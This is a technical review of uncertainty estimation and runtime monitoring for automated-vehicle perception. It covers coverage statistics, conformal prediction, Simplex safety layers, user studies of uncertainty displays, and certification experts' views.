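Good calibration alone does not support a failure-rate claim, because the developer also has to show what share of dangerous failures the monitor catches, under which conditions and with what statistical confidence.

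### The estimate as a fault detector

Aravantinos and Schlicht compare uncertainty estimates with the diagnostic circuits that detect random hardware faults. An engineer designing such a mechanism lists the possible faults, finds a way to detect each one and decides how the system should react. Since a fault is either present or absent, a continuous uncertainty value is useful only for deciding which. The engineer sets a threshold for each fault and measures diagnostic coverage, the share of faults the mechanism detects. ISO 26262 treats 60% coverage as low for hardware, 90% as medium and 99% as high.

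This approach counts detected and undetected faults on labelled data, which is much simpler than determining whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic. A statistician can repeat an experiment and observe how the results vary, but a fixed network always gives the same output for the same image. Sampling several networks produces a spread of outputs, but the spread comes from the networks themselves, so Aravantinos and Schlicht see no guarantee that it matches reality.

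The comparison with hardware is weaker in one respect, because a diagnostic circuit can be physically separate from the part it checks, whereas a detector and its uncertainty estimate usually share training data and often weights. A gap in that data can therefore cause both an error and low uncertainty about it. If the estimate exists only for reported boxes, its coverage of missed pedestrians is also zero.

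### How many failures a test needs

Suppose perception fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, and the monitor flags 95% of those failures. The rate of unflagged failures is then

0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005

or 5 in 100,000 encounters. Raising the coverage to 99% would reduce this to 1 in 100,000.

To support the 99%, the developer has to test the monitor on real failures. If the monitor misses exactly 1% of failures, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 failures with none missed show, at 95% confidence, that the monitor misses at most 1%. A few misses make the test considerably larger:

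| Failures the monitor missed | Failures needed | Encounters needed to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 473,000 |
| 2 | 628 | 628,000 |

The last column assumes that failures occur naturally in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. A better detector fails less often, which makes its monitor harder to test. Engineers can collect failures faster by simulating them or searching for difficult scenes, but they then have to show that these failures resemble the ones on the road.

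Video seems to offer a short cut because a camera delivers 30 frames a second. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian for four seconds, that gives 120 failed frames, so 300 failed frames may come from only three encounters. The frames show the same coat, street and lighting, and a monitor that catches the failure in one frame will probably catch it in the next. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent observations that m correlated ones are worth:

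effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 120 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the result is about 1.1.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated glitches, which disappear when a single pixel changes, from errors on scenes in regions with little training data. Glitches in successive frames are roughly independent, but in a region with little data, one error makes another more likely. The researchers want developers to look for such regions separately, partly because trackers usually assume that errors in successive frames are uncorrelated.

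*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector used on a Boeing aircraft to find vehicles on the runway before landing. In the simplest of three trackers that use the detector's confidence, a score of 0.9 counts as odds of 9 to 1 that the object exists. Its sequential test multiplies the odds from successive frames, as if the frames were independent evidence. Five frames at 0.9 would give odds of 59,049 to 1, but if the same patch of glare caused all five detections, the evidence is hardly stronger than 9 to 1.

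Even 300 independent failures support a claim only about the kinds of failure in the sample. If all 300 involved pedestrians in rain, they would not support a claim about deer or fallen cargo. A developer who lists 20 kinds of fault, as Aravantinos and Schlicht recommend, and wants the same assurance for each needs about 6,000 failures. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and all kinds are equally common, collecting that many takes about six million encounters.

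### What false alarms cost

A monitor that flags every encounter has perfect coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor with 95% coverage also raises an alarm in 2% of the encounters where perception works. Out of 100,000 encounters:

| | Perception fails | Perception works |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 |

Only about 1 alarm in 22 is justified. A car that meets 50 pedestrians an hour would trigger its fallback needlessly about once an hour.

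Needless braking is also dangerous, because another car may be close behind. Assuming braking always prevents the harm from a perception failure, the monitor reduces total harm only if the average stop causes less than 1/22 as much harm as an average unhandled failure. Gentle braking on a quiet street might meet that condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway might not. The developer therefore has to choose the threshold and the fallback together, and test both in the traffic where the car will drive.

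The planner's reaction matters in the same way. Deglurkar and colleagues start from a limit on bad outcomes for the whole system and derive a requirement for one component's uncertainty. In their formula, C is the cost of what the system does, c is the highest acceptable cost and α is the permitted probability of exceeding it:

Σ P(C > c | l, z) P(l | z) P(z) < α

Here, l is a combination of uncertainty and error, such as "low uncertainty, large error", and z is a type of scene. The sum runs over all combinations and scene types.

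Suppose that in one type of scene, a large perception error occurs in 1% of encounters. The car acts dangerously after 20% of the large errors with low uncertainty, after 1% of those with high uncertainty, and in 0.01% of all other encounters. If the limit is 1 dangerous action per 1,000 encounters, at most 42% of the large errors can have low uncertainty. If the planner did not use the uncertainty estimate, the car would act dangerously after 20% of all large errors. The rate would then be about 2 per 1,000 encounters, and improving the estimate could not bring the system within the limit.

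Deglurkar and colleagues calculate these probabilities from recorded or simulated data, so the requirement depends on the quality of that data. Their formula does not yet account for statistical error in the probabilities, but it makes some of the assumptions explicit. Sicking and colleagues describe the step from a maximum collision rate to a threshold for one network as inevitably qualitative.

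### Uncertainty wrappers

Some methods produce a bound instead of a raw score. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-driven Models*, leave the network unchanged and wrap it in a separate component. They attribute uncertainty to three sources: how well the model fits the task, the quality of the current input, and whether the system is being used within its intended scope.

The wrapper assesses input quality using measurements such as rain, darkness or the size of an object in the image. A decision tree sorts labelled examples into groups with different error rates, such as "dry and bright" and "rain at night". The developer then calculates an upper limit for each group's error rate from data not used to build the tree. A separate check covers scope, for example by using satellite positioning to confirm that the car is in a country it was designed for.

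The upper limit on the error rate depends on the amount of data as well as the number of errors. If the network made no errors on 3,000 independent images in the dry and bright group and none on 20 images of rain at night, the observed error rate would be zero in both groups. The upper limit at 95% confidence would be 0.1% for the first group and 14% for the second.

An assessor can read the decision tree and check the count in each group, which is impossible with the weights of an ensemble. But every image in a group gets the same uncertainty estimate, so the wrapper can't distinguish an ordinary pedestrian in the rain from one with an unusual umbrella. The limit also fails if the rain sensor is wrong or the test images don't resemble those on the road.

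### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set or range of answers with a stated chance of containing the true one. It works with any network. For the position of a pedestrian's box, a common version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each one, record the largest distance between an edge of the predicted box and the matching edge of the true box.
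3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest, and take number k in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this distance q.
4. Extend every new box by q pixels on each side.

If Y is the true box and C(X) is the set of all boxes whose edges lie within q pixels of the prediction for image X, then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest distance is 14 pixels, a box extended by 14 pixels will contain the true box at least 90% of the time.

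The proof's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly overconfident, but a poor network needs a larger q, perhaps so large that the extended boxes block the whole road.

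Driving data easily violates exchangeability. If the calibration images were taken in summer and the car drives in snow, the new errors may be larger than nearly all those in the calibration set. Successive frames are also a problem, because 99 frames from one video are not equivalent to 99 separate encounters.

The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If 90% of encounters happen by day and 10% at night, coverage of 95% by day and 45% at night gives exactly 90% overall. The guarantee would then hold even though more than half of the night-time boxes were wrong. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage that one car achieves typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

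Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, but each group then needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples for the method to give a finite q. A 99.9% guarantee therefore needs at least 999 examples per group, and a guarantee of no more than 1 failure in 100,000 needs at least 99,999.

Conformal prediction on bounding boxes also does not cover pedestrians who have no box. Andéol and colleagues extend the method to the confidence threshold, which limits how many objects lose their boxes when low-confidence boxes are discarded. The guarantee is then closer to what a safety case needs, but it still holds only on average and for exchangeable data.

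### The EASA and Daedalean objections

Cima and colleagues, whose joint project for EASA and Daedalean ended in 2021, raise a more basic objection. They think the uncertainty a network learns to predict makes sense only for data from its training distribution, which is consistent with the warning from Arnez and colleagues about variance heads.

A system that relies on learned uncertainty therefore needs another component to detect unfamiliar inputs. Cima and colleagues suggest checking altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast, with some checks run on small areas of the image because glare can hide one aircraft while the image as a whole looks normal. They warn that correcting the brightness can cause such a check to miss a poor image, because a dark image still lacks detail after software has brought its average brightness within range.

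More complex checks first compress the image into a short list of numbers, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, too many for most statistical tests. If the compressed data look unlike the training data, the original images must differ too. But an unusual image may still look familiar after compression, if the detail that made it unusual has been removed. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to estimate how often unfamiliar inputs get past the check. That estimate is another failure rate that needs supporting evidence.

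They also examine using a trusted monitor to guard an untrusted network. In a design from the standards body ASTM, a safety monitor checks a complex function and switches to a simple recovery function when something goes wrong. One example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to help it taxi along a runway's centre line. The monitor stops the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if a conventional vision program's output conflicts with the network's, or if the image looks unfamiliar.

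Cima and colleagues accept that this can work in some cases, but they see three problems:

- The fallback may not be safe. Stopping is simple, but a runway or a motorway is a bad place to stand still.
- The monitor may have to be as complex as the network. To notice that a detector has missed an aircraft, a monitor has to find the aircraft itself.
- The combination can behave in unexpected ways, especially at the moment when control switches over.

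They conclude that once a monitor is complex enough to detect the faults, engineers can probably build a more reliable system by adding that complexity to the monitored network instead. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and would not make the network perform its task correctly. They want the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar inputs to meet a high assurance level together, and they would not lower that level because the system has a monitor.

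A strong argument against using an ensemble or a second neural network as the main safeguard is that such a monitor would need training data, tests and a safety argument much like the detector's own.

### A separate safety layer

Designers of runtime assurance reply that a monitor can be simpler than the network if it has an easier task. The car's detector has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists and locate them accurately, but a safety layer may only need to detect whether something solid is in the way.

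Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program groups lidar points into obstacles. The program has no learned weights, so engineers can prove when it will find an obstacle. At distance x, it is certain to detect anything whose height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, for example, the program would detect everything at least 0.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres. The detection distance and the car's braking ability then give a maximum safe speed. Below that speed, the safety layer can stop the car in time if the neural network misses an obstacle.

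The older design brakes needlessly because it also reacts to objects beside the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the neural network's lane markings. The layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

They tested this in the Carla simulator with a parked obstacle. To imitate a missed object, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with the obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each situation.

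| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With lane markings | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Each run ended when the car came to a full stop, so neither safe design could complete the route with an obstacle in its lane. In another simulator, the safety layer sent the planner the obstacle's location, and the car steered around it in 29 of 39 runs.

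Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The case for the design rests on the proof, which depends on several assumptions, including that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The guarantee would not have covered the woman in Tempe, who was walking across the road. Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

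They also assume that lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. They argue that wrongly detected lane markings would endanger the car anyway, just as faulty brakes would. But in their test, both outputs come from one end-to-end model with the same sensors. If glare or an error in a shared part of the network corrupts both, the safety layer may classify a real obstacle in the car's lane as harmless. By their own analysis, the safety layer must not use any function whose faults could also corrupt the obstacle detector. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the two outputs fail independently.

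Despite these limits, the design addresses part of the objection from Cima and colleagues. For solid, stationary obstacles, a monitor can be much simpler than the detector, and engineers can verify it without knowing anything about the detector's weights. The safety claim here does not depend on the network's uncertainty estimates, but the car could still use them to slow down before the safety layer has to brake, which would make the ride smoother.

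### Failure rates for each situation

A safety case that relies on measured failure rates must account for changing conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose collecting the data in shadow mode, in which a detector runs in real traffic without influencing the car. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and count successes and failures separately for each.

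Each count produces an estimate of the success rate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. With r successes and s failures, and with no initial preference for either outcome, these are

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This uncertainty reflects how little evidence there is about a situation and is not directly connected to the confidence the detector assigns to a box. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector on the BDD100K driving images. Their success rate is recall, the share of people in the images that the detector found.

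| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
| Rain at night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The pooled figure is badly wrong for fog, despite its apparent precision. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a reason to collect more data or restrict the car's use. The data on the 22 people already support a stronger conclusion. If the 22 are independent cases, recall in fog is below one half at 99% confidence. However, several of them may have been in the same photograph, which would weaken the evidence.

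When the method recombines all situations, the estimated recall is still 0.65. Its uncertainty is 21 times as high as in the pooled count but is only 0.0017, so an assessor has to look at the separate situations to find the problem in fog.

The method also relies on assigning each image to the right situation. Software can split the evidence from an uncertain image, for example by counting a failure as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. Wrongly assigning just 1% of the people seen on clear days to fog at dawn or dusk would add about 42 people to the 22 real cases and raise the estimated recall from 0.25 to about 0.51. Herd and colleagues found the same weakness when they deliberately moved clear-day evidence into rarer situations.

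In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) include the conditions in the runtime estimate. Their example is a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a hidden pedestrian, and trace what could cause it, including fog, poor lighting and high speed. They turn this chain of causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The network combines the current conditions with the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout and with measures of how complete the data and tests were.

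In dense fog, the combined confidence can fall even when the dropout passes agree. This could help reveal confident errors, which dropout alone would miss. But experts supply the initial conditional probabilities, so the output may look more exact than the knowledge behind it. One data measure is the share of relevant scenes in the dataset. By that measure, 500 foggy images out of 1,000 score far better than 5,000 out of a million, although the larger set has ten times as many foggy images.

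Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to learn safe operating limits from simulations. Two of the printed rules contradict each other. Under the same light, fog and sun conditions, one excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other allows speeds above 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe the software as a proof of concept, and an engineer would need to review such rules before a car used them.

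### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case can be wrong even if every number in it is correct. *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine-Learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) examines assurance uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the argument supports its conclusion. Burton and Herd look for weaknesses in the context the argument assumes, the evidence, and the inference from the evidence to the claim.

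For the pedestrian monitor, the context includes the assumption that the operational design domain describes the roads correctly. The evidence may be unsound if annotators missed some of the same pedestrians as the detector. The inference may fail if the monitor catches 99% of failures in recorded images but fewer when its braking changes what the camera sees.

A rough calculation shows how much such doubts can matter. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure of the context, 95% sure of the evidence and 90% sure of the inference. If these doubts are independent, the whole argument is sound with a probability of about 77%. Suppose also that unflagged failures occur in 1 of 100,000 encounters if the argument is sound and, at worst, in 1 of 1,000 if it is not. The expected rate in the worst case is

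0.77 × 0.00001 + 0.23 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00024

or 24 in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. The percentages are judgements that nobody can measure precisely, so the result is useful mainly for comparing possible improvements.

Burton and Herd conclude that a developer needs qualitative arguments as well as numbers, and has to keep revising both with data from the road. In the example, running more tests of the same kind would barely change the figure of 24 in 100,000. An independent check that removed all doubt about the evidence would lower it to about 20, and removing all doubt about either the context or the inference would lower it to about 15.

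## How do displayed uncertainties affect users?

A safety case for a partly automated car usually relies on the driver to take over when the software cannot handle a situation. The car's developer therefore needs evidence of what drivers do when the car displays an uncertainty estimate. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where researchers have displayed uncertainty as faces, bars, heartbeats, coloured lines and percentages.

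### Safer takeovers

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, put 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes. The participants searched for targets on a tablet, which stood in for whatever people do when they don't have to steer. Fog came and went at four densities. One group also saw a stylised heartbeat in the instrument cluster, with a number that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second each time the number rose.

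In the thickest fog, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right. At 70 mph, a car travels about 220 metres in 7 seconds, and visibility was about 90 metres, so the driver had to act before the obstacle came into view. The table gives the averages, where time to collision is the time left before impact if neither vehicle changes its speed.

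| | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the driver first steered, braked or accelerated | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Greatest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant. Both groups reacted about equally fast, so the extra 1.1 seconds probably came from knowing more about the road beforehand. In the last 40 seconds before the request, the heartbeat group spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the 40 seconds before that, while the other group's attention barely changed. The heartbeat group also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation halfway through and blanked the screens.

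Both groups could see the fog through the windscreen, but only the group with the display adapted to it. The others may not have realised that fog impairs the car's sensors as well as their own vision.

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) had already reported a longer time to collision with a much simpler display, an uncertain-face symbol that appeared in unclear situations. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars in the instrument cluster. Kunze and colleagues report that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but still took over faster than drivers without them. Kunze's team did not find faster takeovers in their own study, perhaps because the tablet task kept both groups awake.

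Pilots have also benefited from seeing a system's confidence. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw its confidence updated continually, and they had fewer stalls caused by icing and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Both groups had some information about reliability, so the benefit must have come from the updates. However, the aid assessed icing, and pilots might use confidence in a camera's view of the runway differently.

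### The cost in attention

Drivers who saw the heartbeat display found fewer targets on the tablet than those who did not, even in clear air when the displayed number was lowest, because they kept checking for changes. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the display, during which they were not looking at the road. They also reported more effort and particularly disliked having to keep watching the display. The other workload scores and the participants' own heart rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

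Finding fewer targets does not reduce safety, and a designer would want this result in fog. The annoyance matters more in the long run because a driver who finds a display tiresome may switch it off or stop looking at it. A 20-minute session is too short to show this.

*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) tested uncertainty displays with a stronger distraction. During a 14-minute simulated drive through a city and its suburbs, 215 participants watched short documentaries that appeared to float above the road. The car drove itself, but they had to be ready to take over. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw wing-shaped bars beside the video, which grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For a third, the words "check environment" replaced the video whenever uncertainty was high.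 The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

| Group | Seconds spent looking at the video area | The same, without periods of high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 | 430 |
| Bars | 512 | 465 |
| Interruptions | 376 | 352 |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 | 332 |

The bars did not get people to look at the road more. The group with bars watched slightly more video than the group without them, although that difference could be chance. Interrupting the video did get people to look at the road more, and they kept checking it after the video returned (last column), so the effect was not just due to the missing picture. The interrupted group remembered the documentaries about as well as everyone else and rated the system as equally usable.

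When a pedestrian seemed about to step into the road near the end, the group with only the bars looked up noticeably late. The researchers judged this from gaze maps, not from measured reaction times. Participants never had to take over, so the study shows where they looked but not how well they would have driven.

It is unclear why a heartbeat display drew people's eyes to the road and coloured bars did not. Kunze's participants had practised for at least half an hour, including several emergency manoeuvres, and their search task was less absorbing than the film in Gerber's study. Gerber and colleagues suggest that the bars leave viewers to decide whether to interrupt a film they are enjoying. This fits their results, including that the same bars did no harm when an interruption followed.

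### Trust

Beller and colleagues found that people trusted the automation more with the uncertain face, whereas Helldin and colleagues found that people trusted it less with the bars. This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because higher trust is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. Trust does affect behaviour. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

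A better test is whether trust rises and falls with the car's reliability. Kunze and colleagues asked the drivers several times during the trip to rate their trust in the car as a percentage. Only the group that saw the heartbeat display trusted the car less in fog. In clear air, both groups trusted the car about equally, so the display lowered trust only when the car was less reliable.

Displays can also raise trust in a car that has not improved. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) showed 238 people online an almost seven-minute video of a real drive. Each participant saw coloured lines on the road for the car's planned path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. Blue meant high certainty and red meant low. Showing the planned path raised trust from 3.4 to 3.7 on a five-point scale.

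A more worrying result from the same study is that people may credit a car with better driving because it displays more. On a seven-point scale, people who saw no lines rated the car's steering 5.1, while people who saw only the predictions for other vehicles rated it 6.0. The ratings for braking and acceleration rose from 4.9 to 5.6. Everyone had watched a recording of the same drive, in which the researchers drove the car by hand. All the lines had colours for uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the lines. The paper's summary also says that the predictions made people feel safer, but its own test found no significant difference.

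In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to adjust 16 features of a similar windscreen display for each passenger. The goal was to raise ratings of trust, perceived safety and several other qualities while keeping mental effort low. Ratings among the 74 online participants improved over three days. This is the wrong target for a safety case, because the algorithm will favour designs that people trust, and the ratings don't measure whether that trust is justified.

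### Scripted uncertainty

In most of these experiments, no perception model produced the uncertainty.

| Study | People | Display | Where the uncertainty came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunze and colleagues | 34 in a driving simulator | heartbeat and number | the fog level, set in advance |
| Gerber and colleagues | 215 in a driving simulator | bars, interruptions | ratings of the drive by 18 experts |
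| Colley and colleagues (2023), first study | 280 online | lines with colour, fading or different shapes | distance along a known route |
| Colley and colleagues (2023), second study | 238 online | coloured lines | a neural network that predicts paths |

Scripting the display makes the experiment cleaner, because every driver sees the same thing at the same moment, but it also makes the display more reliable than a real one. In Kunze's study, the car failed only once, when the heartbeat was at its maximum. Drivers never saw the car make an error while the display showed confidence, so the extra 1.1 seconds measures the benefit of a display that correctly signals the only failure.

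Suppose, as an invented example, that a real uncertainty estimate rose before only 60% of failures. Drivers who got the warning might still have a time to collision of 2.77 seconds, as in the experiment. If the others relaxed because the display showed low uncertainty, and then crashed, their time to collision would be zero. The average would be 0.6 × 2.77, or 1.66 seconds, slightly better than the 1.64 seconds without a display, even though 40% of the failures ended in a crash. Developers should therefore test drivers with the car's own estimates, errors included, and count the worst outcomes separately. The RWTH Aachen test car shows passengers the uncertainties from its own detector, so its display could be used for such a test.

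Even the one study that used a real model left out some of the model's uncertainty. The network predicted six possible paths for each vehicle, each with a probability, and Colley and colleagues drew only the most probable one to keep the picture clear. If the network gave a vehicle a 40% probability of going straight on and a 35% probability of turning left across the road, a passenger would see only a line going straight on. The colour could show doubt about that line, but it could not show the possible left turn, which a driver would need to prepare for.

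### Low uncertainty is not safety

People tend to take a high displayed confidence as permission to proceed. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pedestrians. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car with a screen on its front that showed "Pedestrian Detected" and either 90% or 20%. The car always braked in the same way, stopped, and projected a green crossing onto the road, but people felt safer and trusted it more when the number was 90%. One participant would cross at 90% and wait at 20%.

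The number stood in for the car's confidence that it had detected the pedestrian and understood that she wanted to cross. It did not cover the brakes or a second car in the other lane. A driver looking at a dashboard of high-confidence detections has even less complete information, because an object the detector has missed does not appear on the display. The drivers in Helldin's experiment looked away for longer when they had the bars, which was sensible as long as the display was right but would be dangerous if the detector missed a pedestrian ahead.

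Some readers go further and take the score as a measure of crash risk. Another of Luo's participants said that "even 95% or 85% confidence feels insecure", which would make sense if the remaining 5% were the chance of being run over. If the detector is calibrated, a score of 0.95 means there is a 5% chance that the box contains no pedestrian, and braking for an empty patch of road seldom hurts anyone. A passenger who reads that score as a 5% risk of collision overestimates the danger and mistakes a possible false alarm for a possible crash.

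Like people on a street, the participants had no explanation of the number beforehand. Seven thought it was the car's confidence or certainty, six thought it was the car's accuracy in detecting them, and four thought it was the battery level.

### Wrong numbers and too many warnings

People who rely on a stated confidence will also rely on it when it is badly calibrated. Some evidence that people do rely on it comes from medicine. In an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that a low displayed confidence reduced people's trust in the AI and their agreement with it, and made them take longer, while a high confidence raised trust slightly. Clinicians can take extra time, but a driver at 70 mph travels 31 metres for every second of hesitation, so an underconfident display could do harm as well as an overconfident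 one.

To measure the harm from miscalibration, an experiment has to vary the confidence and the correctness of the advice separately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does this for aircraft identification. Cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft, then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The recommendation could be right or wrong, and its source could have high or low confidence, so the design included confident wrong advice, which Kunze's experiment lacked. "Confidence" referred to how thoroughly the source had been tested and trained rather than to a score for a single image, but the design would suit a driving simulator.

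Frequent warnings cause a different problem if few of them are justified, because most people would learn that they mean nothing. In the earlier example, only 1 in 22 of the runtime monitor's alarms was justified. If that car passed every alarm on to its driver, the driver would get about one an hour, but a justified one only about once in 21 hours of driving.

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. This would make the monitor much less useful in a safety case. Out of 100,000 encounters, the monitor flags 95 failures and misses 5. If the driver ignored half the alarms, about 48 of the flagged failures would also go unhandled, raising the total from 5 to about 53.

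The driving experiments give only indirect evidence of how quickly people stop responding to uncertainty displays. In Gerber's study, participants who had only the bars often ignored them, and the difference between how much they and the other groups watched the road grew during the drive. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who watched a visual uncertainty display for a long time began to miss changes in it. A developer would have to make a claim about months of commuting with a real rate of false alarms, and neither result comes from those conditions.

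### Numbers, colours, icons and vibrations

No display format has clearly outperformed the others. Colley and colleagues' first study compared twelve ways of drawing a vehicle's predicted path, using a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without colour and with or without fading towards the uncertain end. Each of the 280 participants watched one two-minute video, which for some showed no path. Trust, perceived safety and mental effort did not differ significantly between any of the twelve designs and the video without a path. With about 20 people per video, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

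The paper's results do not establish its summary's claim that colour conveys uncertainty best. The team chose the coloured line for their second study partly because earlier research had favoured colour. Their evidence against fading is somewhat stronger, since people generally reported understanding the situation better without it. Fading also has a drawback for boxes around objects, because the pedestrian with a score of 0.42 would get the faintest outline on the screen even though the driver most needs to look at her.

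An icon such as the uncertain face is quick to read but can show only a few levels. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat because people struggle to distinguish slight differences in facial expression, and their drivers did behave differently at intermediate levels of fog. A number can show any level, but people have to know what it measures. In Luo's experiment, a percentage was still easier to understand than a car that hesitated by slowing down, speeding up and slowing down again, which some participants took for a fault. The comparison is slightly biased toward the percentage, because the cars that displayed it also braked smoothly.

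Reading a screen takes drivers' eyes off the road, so Kunze's group later moved the information to a strip of light and a vibrating seat. A spoken warning would also let drivers keep watching the road, and it could name the problem, for example "fog, sensors limited". However, it would take a second or two to say, and none of the experiments described here tested one.

Remote operators may need a different uncertainty display from drivers in the car. A driver in the car can check the displayed uncertainty against conditions outside, such as fog, whereas a remote driver depends on what the car sends. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), 18 people, most with little or no experience of remote driving, steered full-sized vehicles around a circuit to test a bird's-eye view built from combined sensor data. The researchers measured how closely the drivers kept to a reference path and how precisely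 they stopped at a line. These measurements test whether the view helps drivers position the car. A test of displayed uncertainty would also need errors in the view, such as a missing parked car, and a comparison between drivers who are shown which parts of the view are doubtful and drivers who are not.

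## How can uncertainty evidence mislead an assessor?

An assessor usually has only the tables and plots in the developer's report, whereas a driver who doubts a displayed uncertainty can look at the road. The developer chose which bounding boxes, recordings and measures to use, so the report can give a false impression of the detector even if every number in it is correct.

### What certification experts expect

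Fresz and colleagues interviewed their 15 experts between January and March 2024. They recruited the experts through their own contacts, and all 15 came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, so experts in other countries may think differently.

Opinions on explanation methods such as saliency maps fell into two groups. Some experts expected the methods to have little influence on certification, either because performance thresholds already exist or because explanations of complex systems can't be reliable enough. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, wanted them included because they reveal faults early. But even these supporters often described an explanation as one small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection. The paper rates each expert's expectation:

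| Expected impact of explanation methods on certification | Experts |
|---|---|
| Low | 3 |
| Low to medium | 3 |
| Medium | 8 |
| Medium to high | 1 |

These ratings are a little more favourable than the paper's summary, which expects a limited impact. Thirteen of the 15 experts thought the methods were not yet as good as they should be. One expert had used them to find errors in an image model, while others had seen projects fail because the explanations were too complex.

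The experts expected other methods to matter more for certification, including uncertainty quantification, formal verification of specific properties and using one AI system to examine another. The paper does not report how many experts named each. Uncertainty estimates may appeal partly because developers can compare them with actual errors, whereas almost all the experts agreed that explainability cannot truly be measured, or only with user studies.

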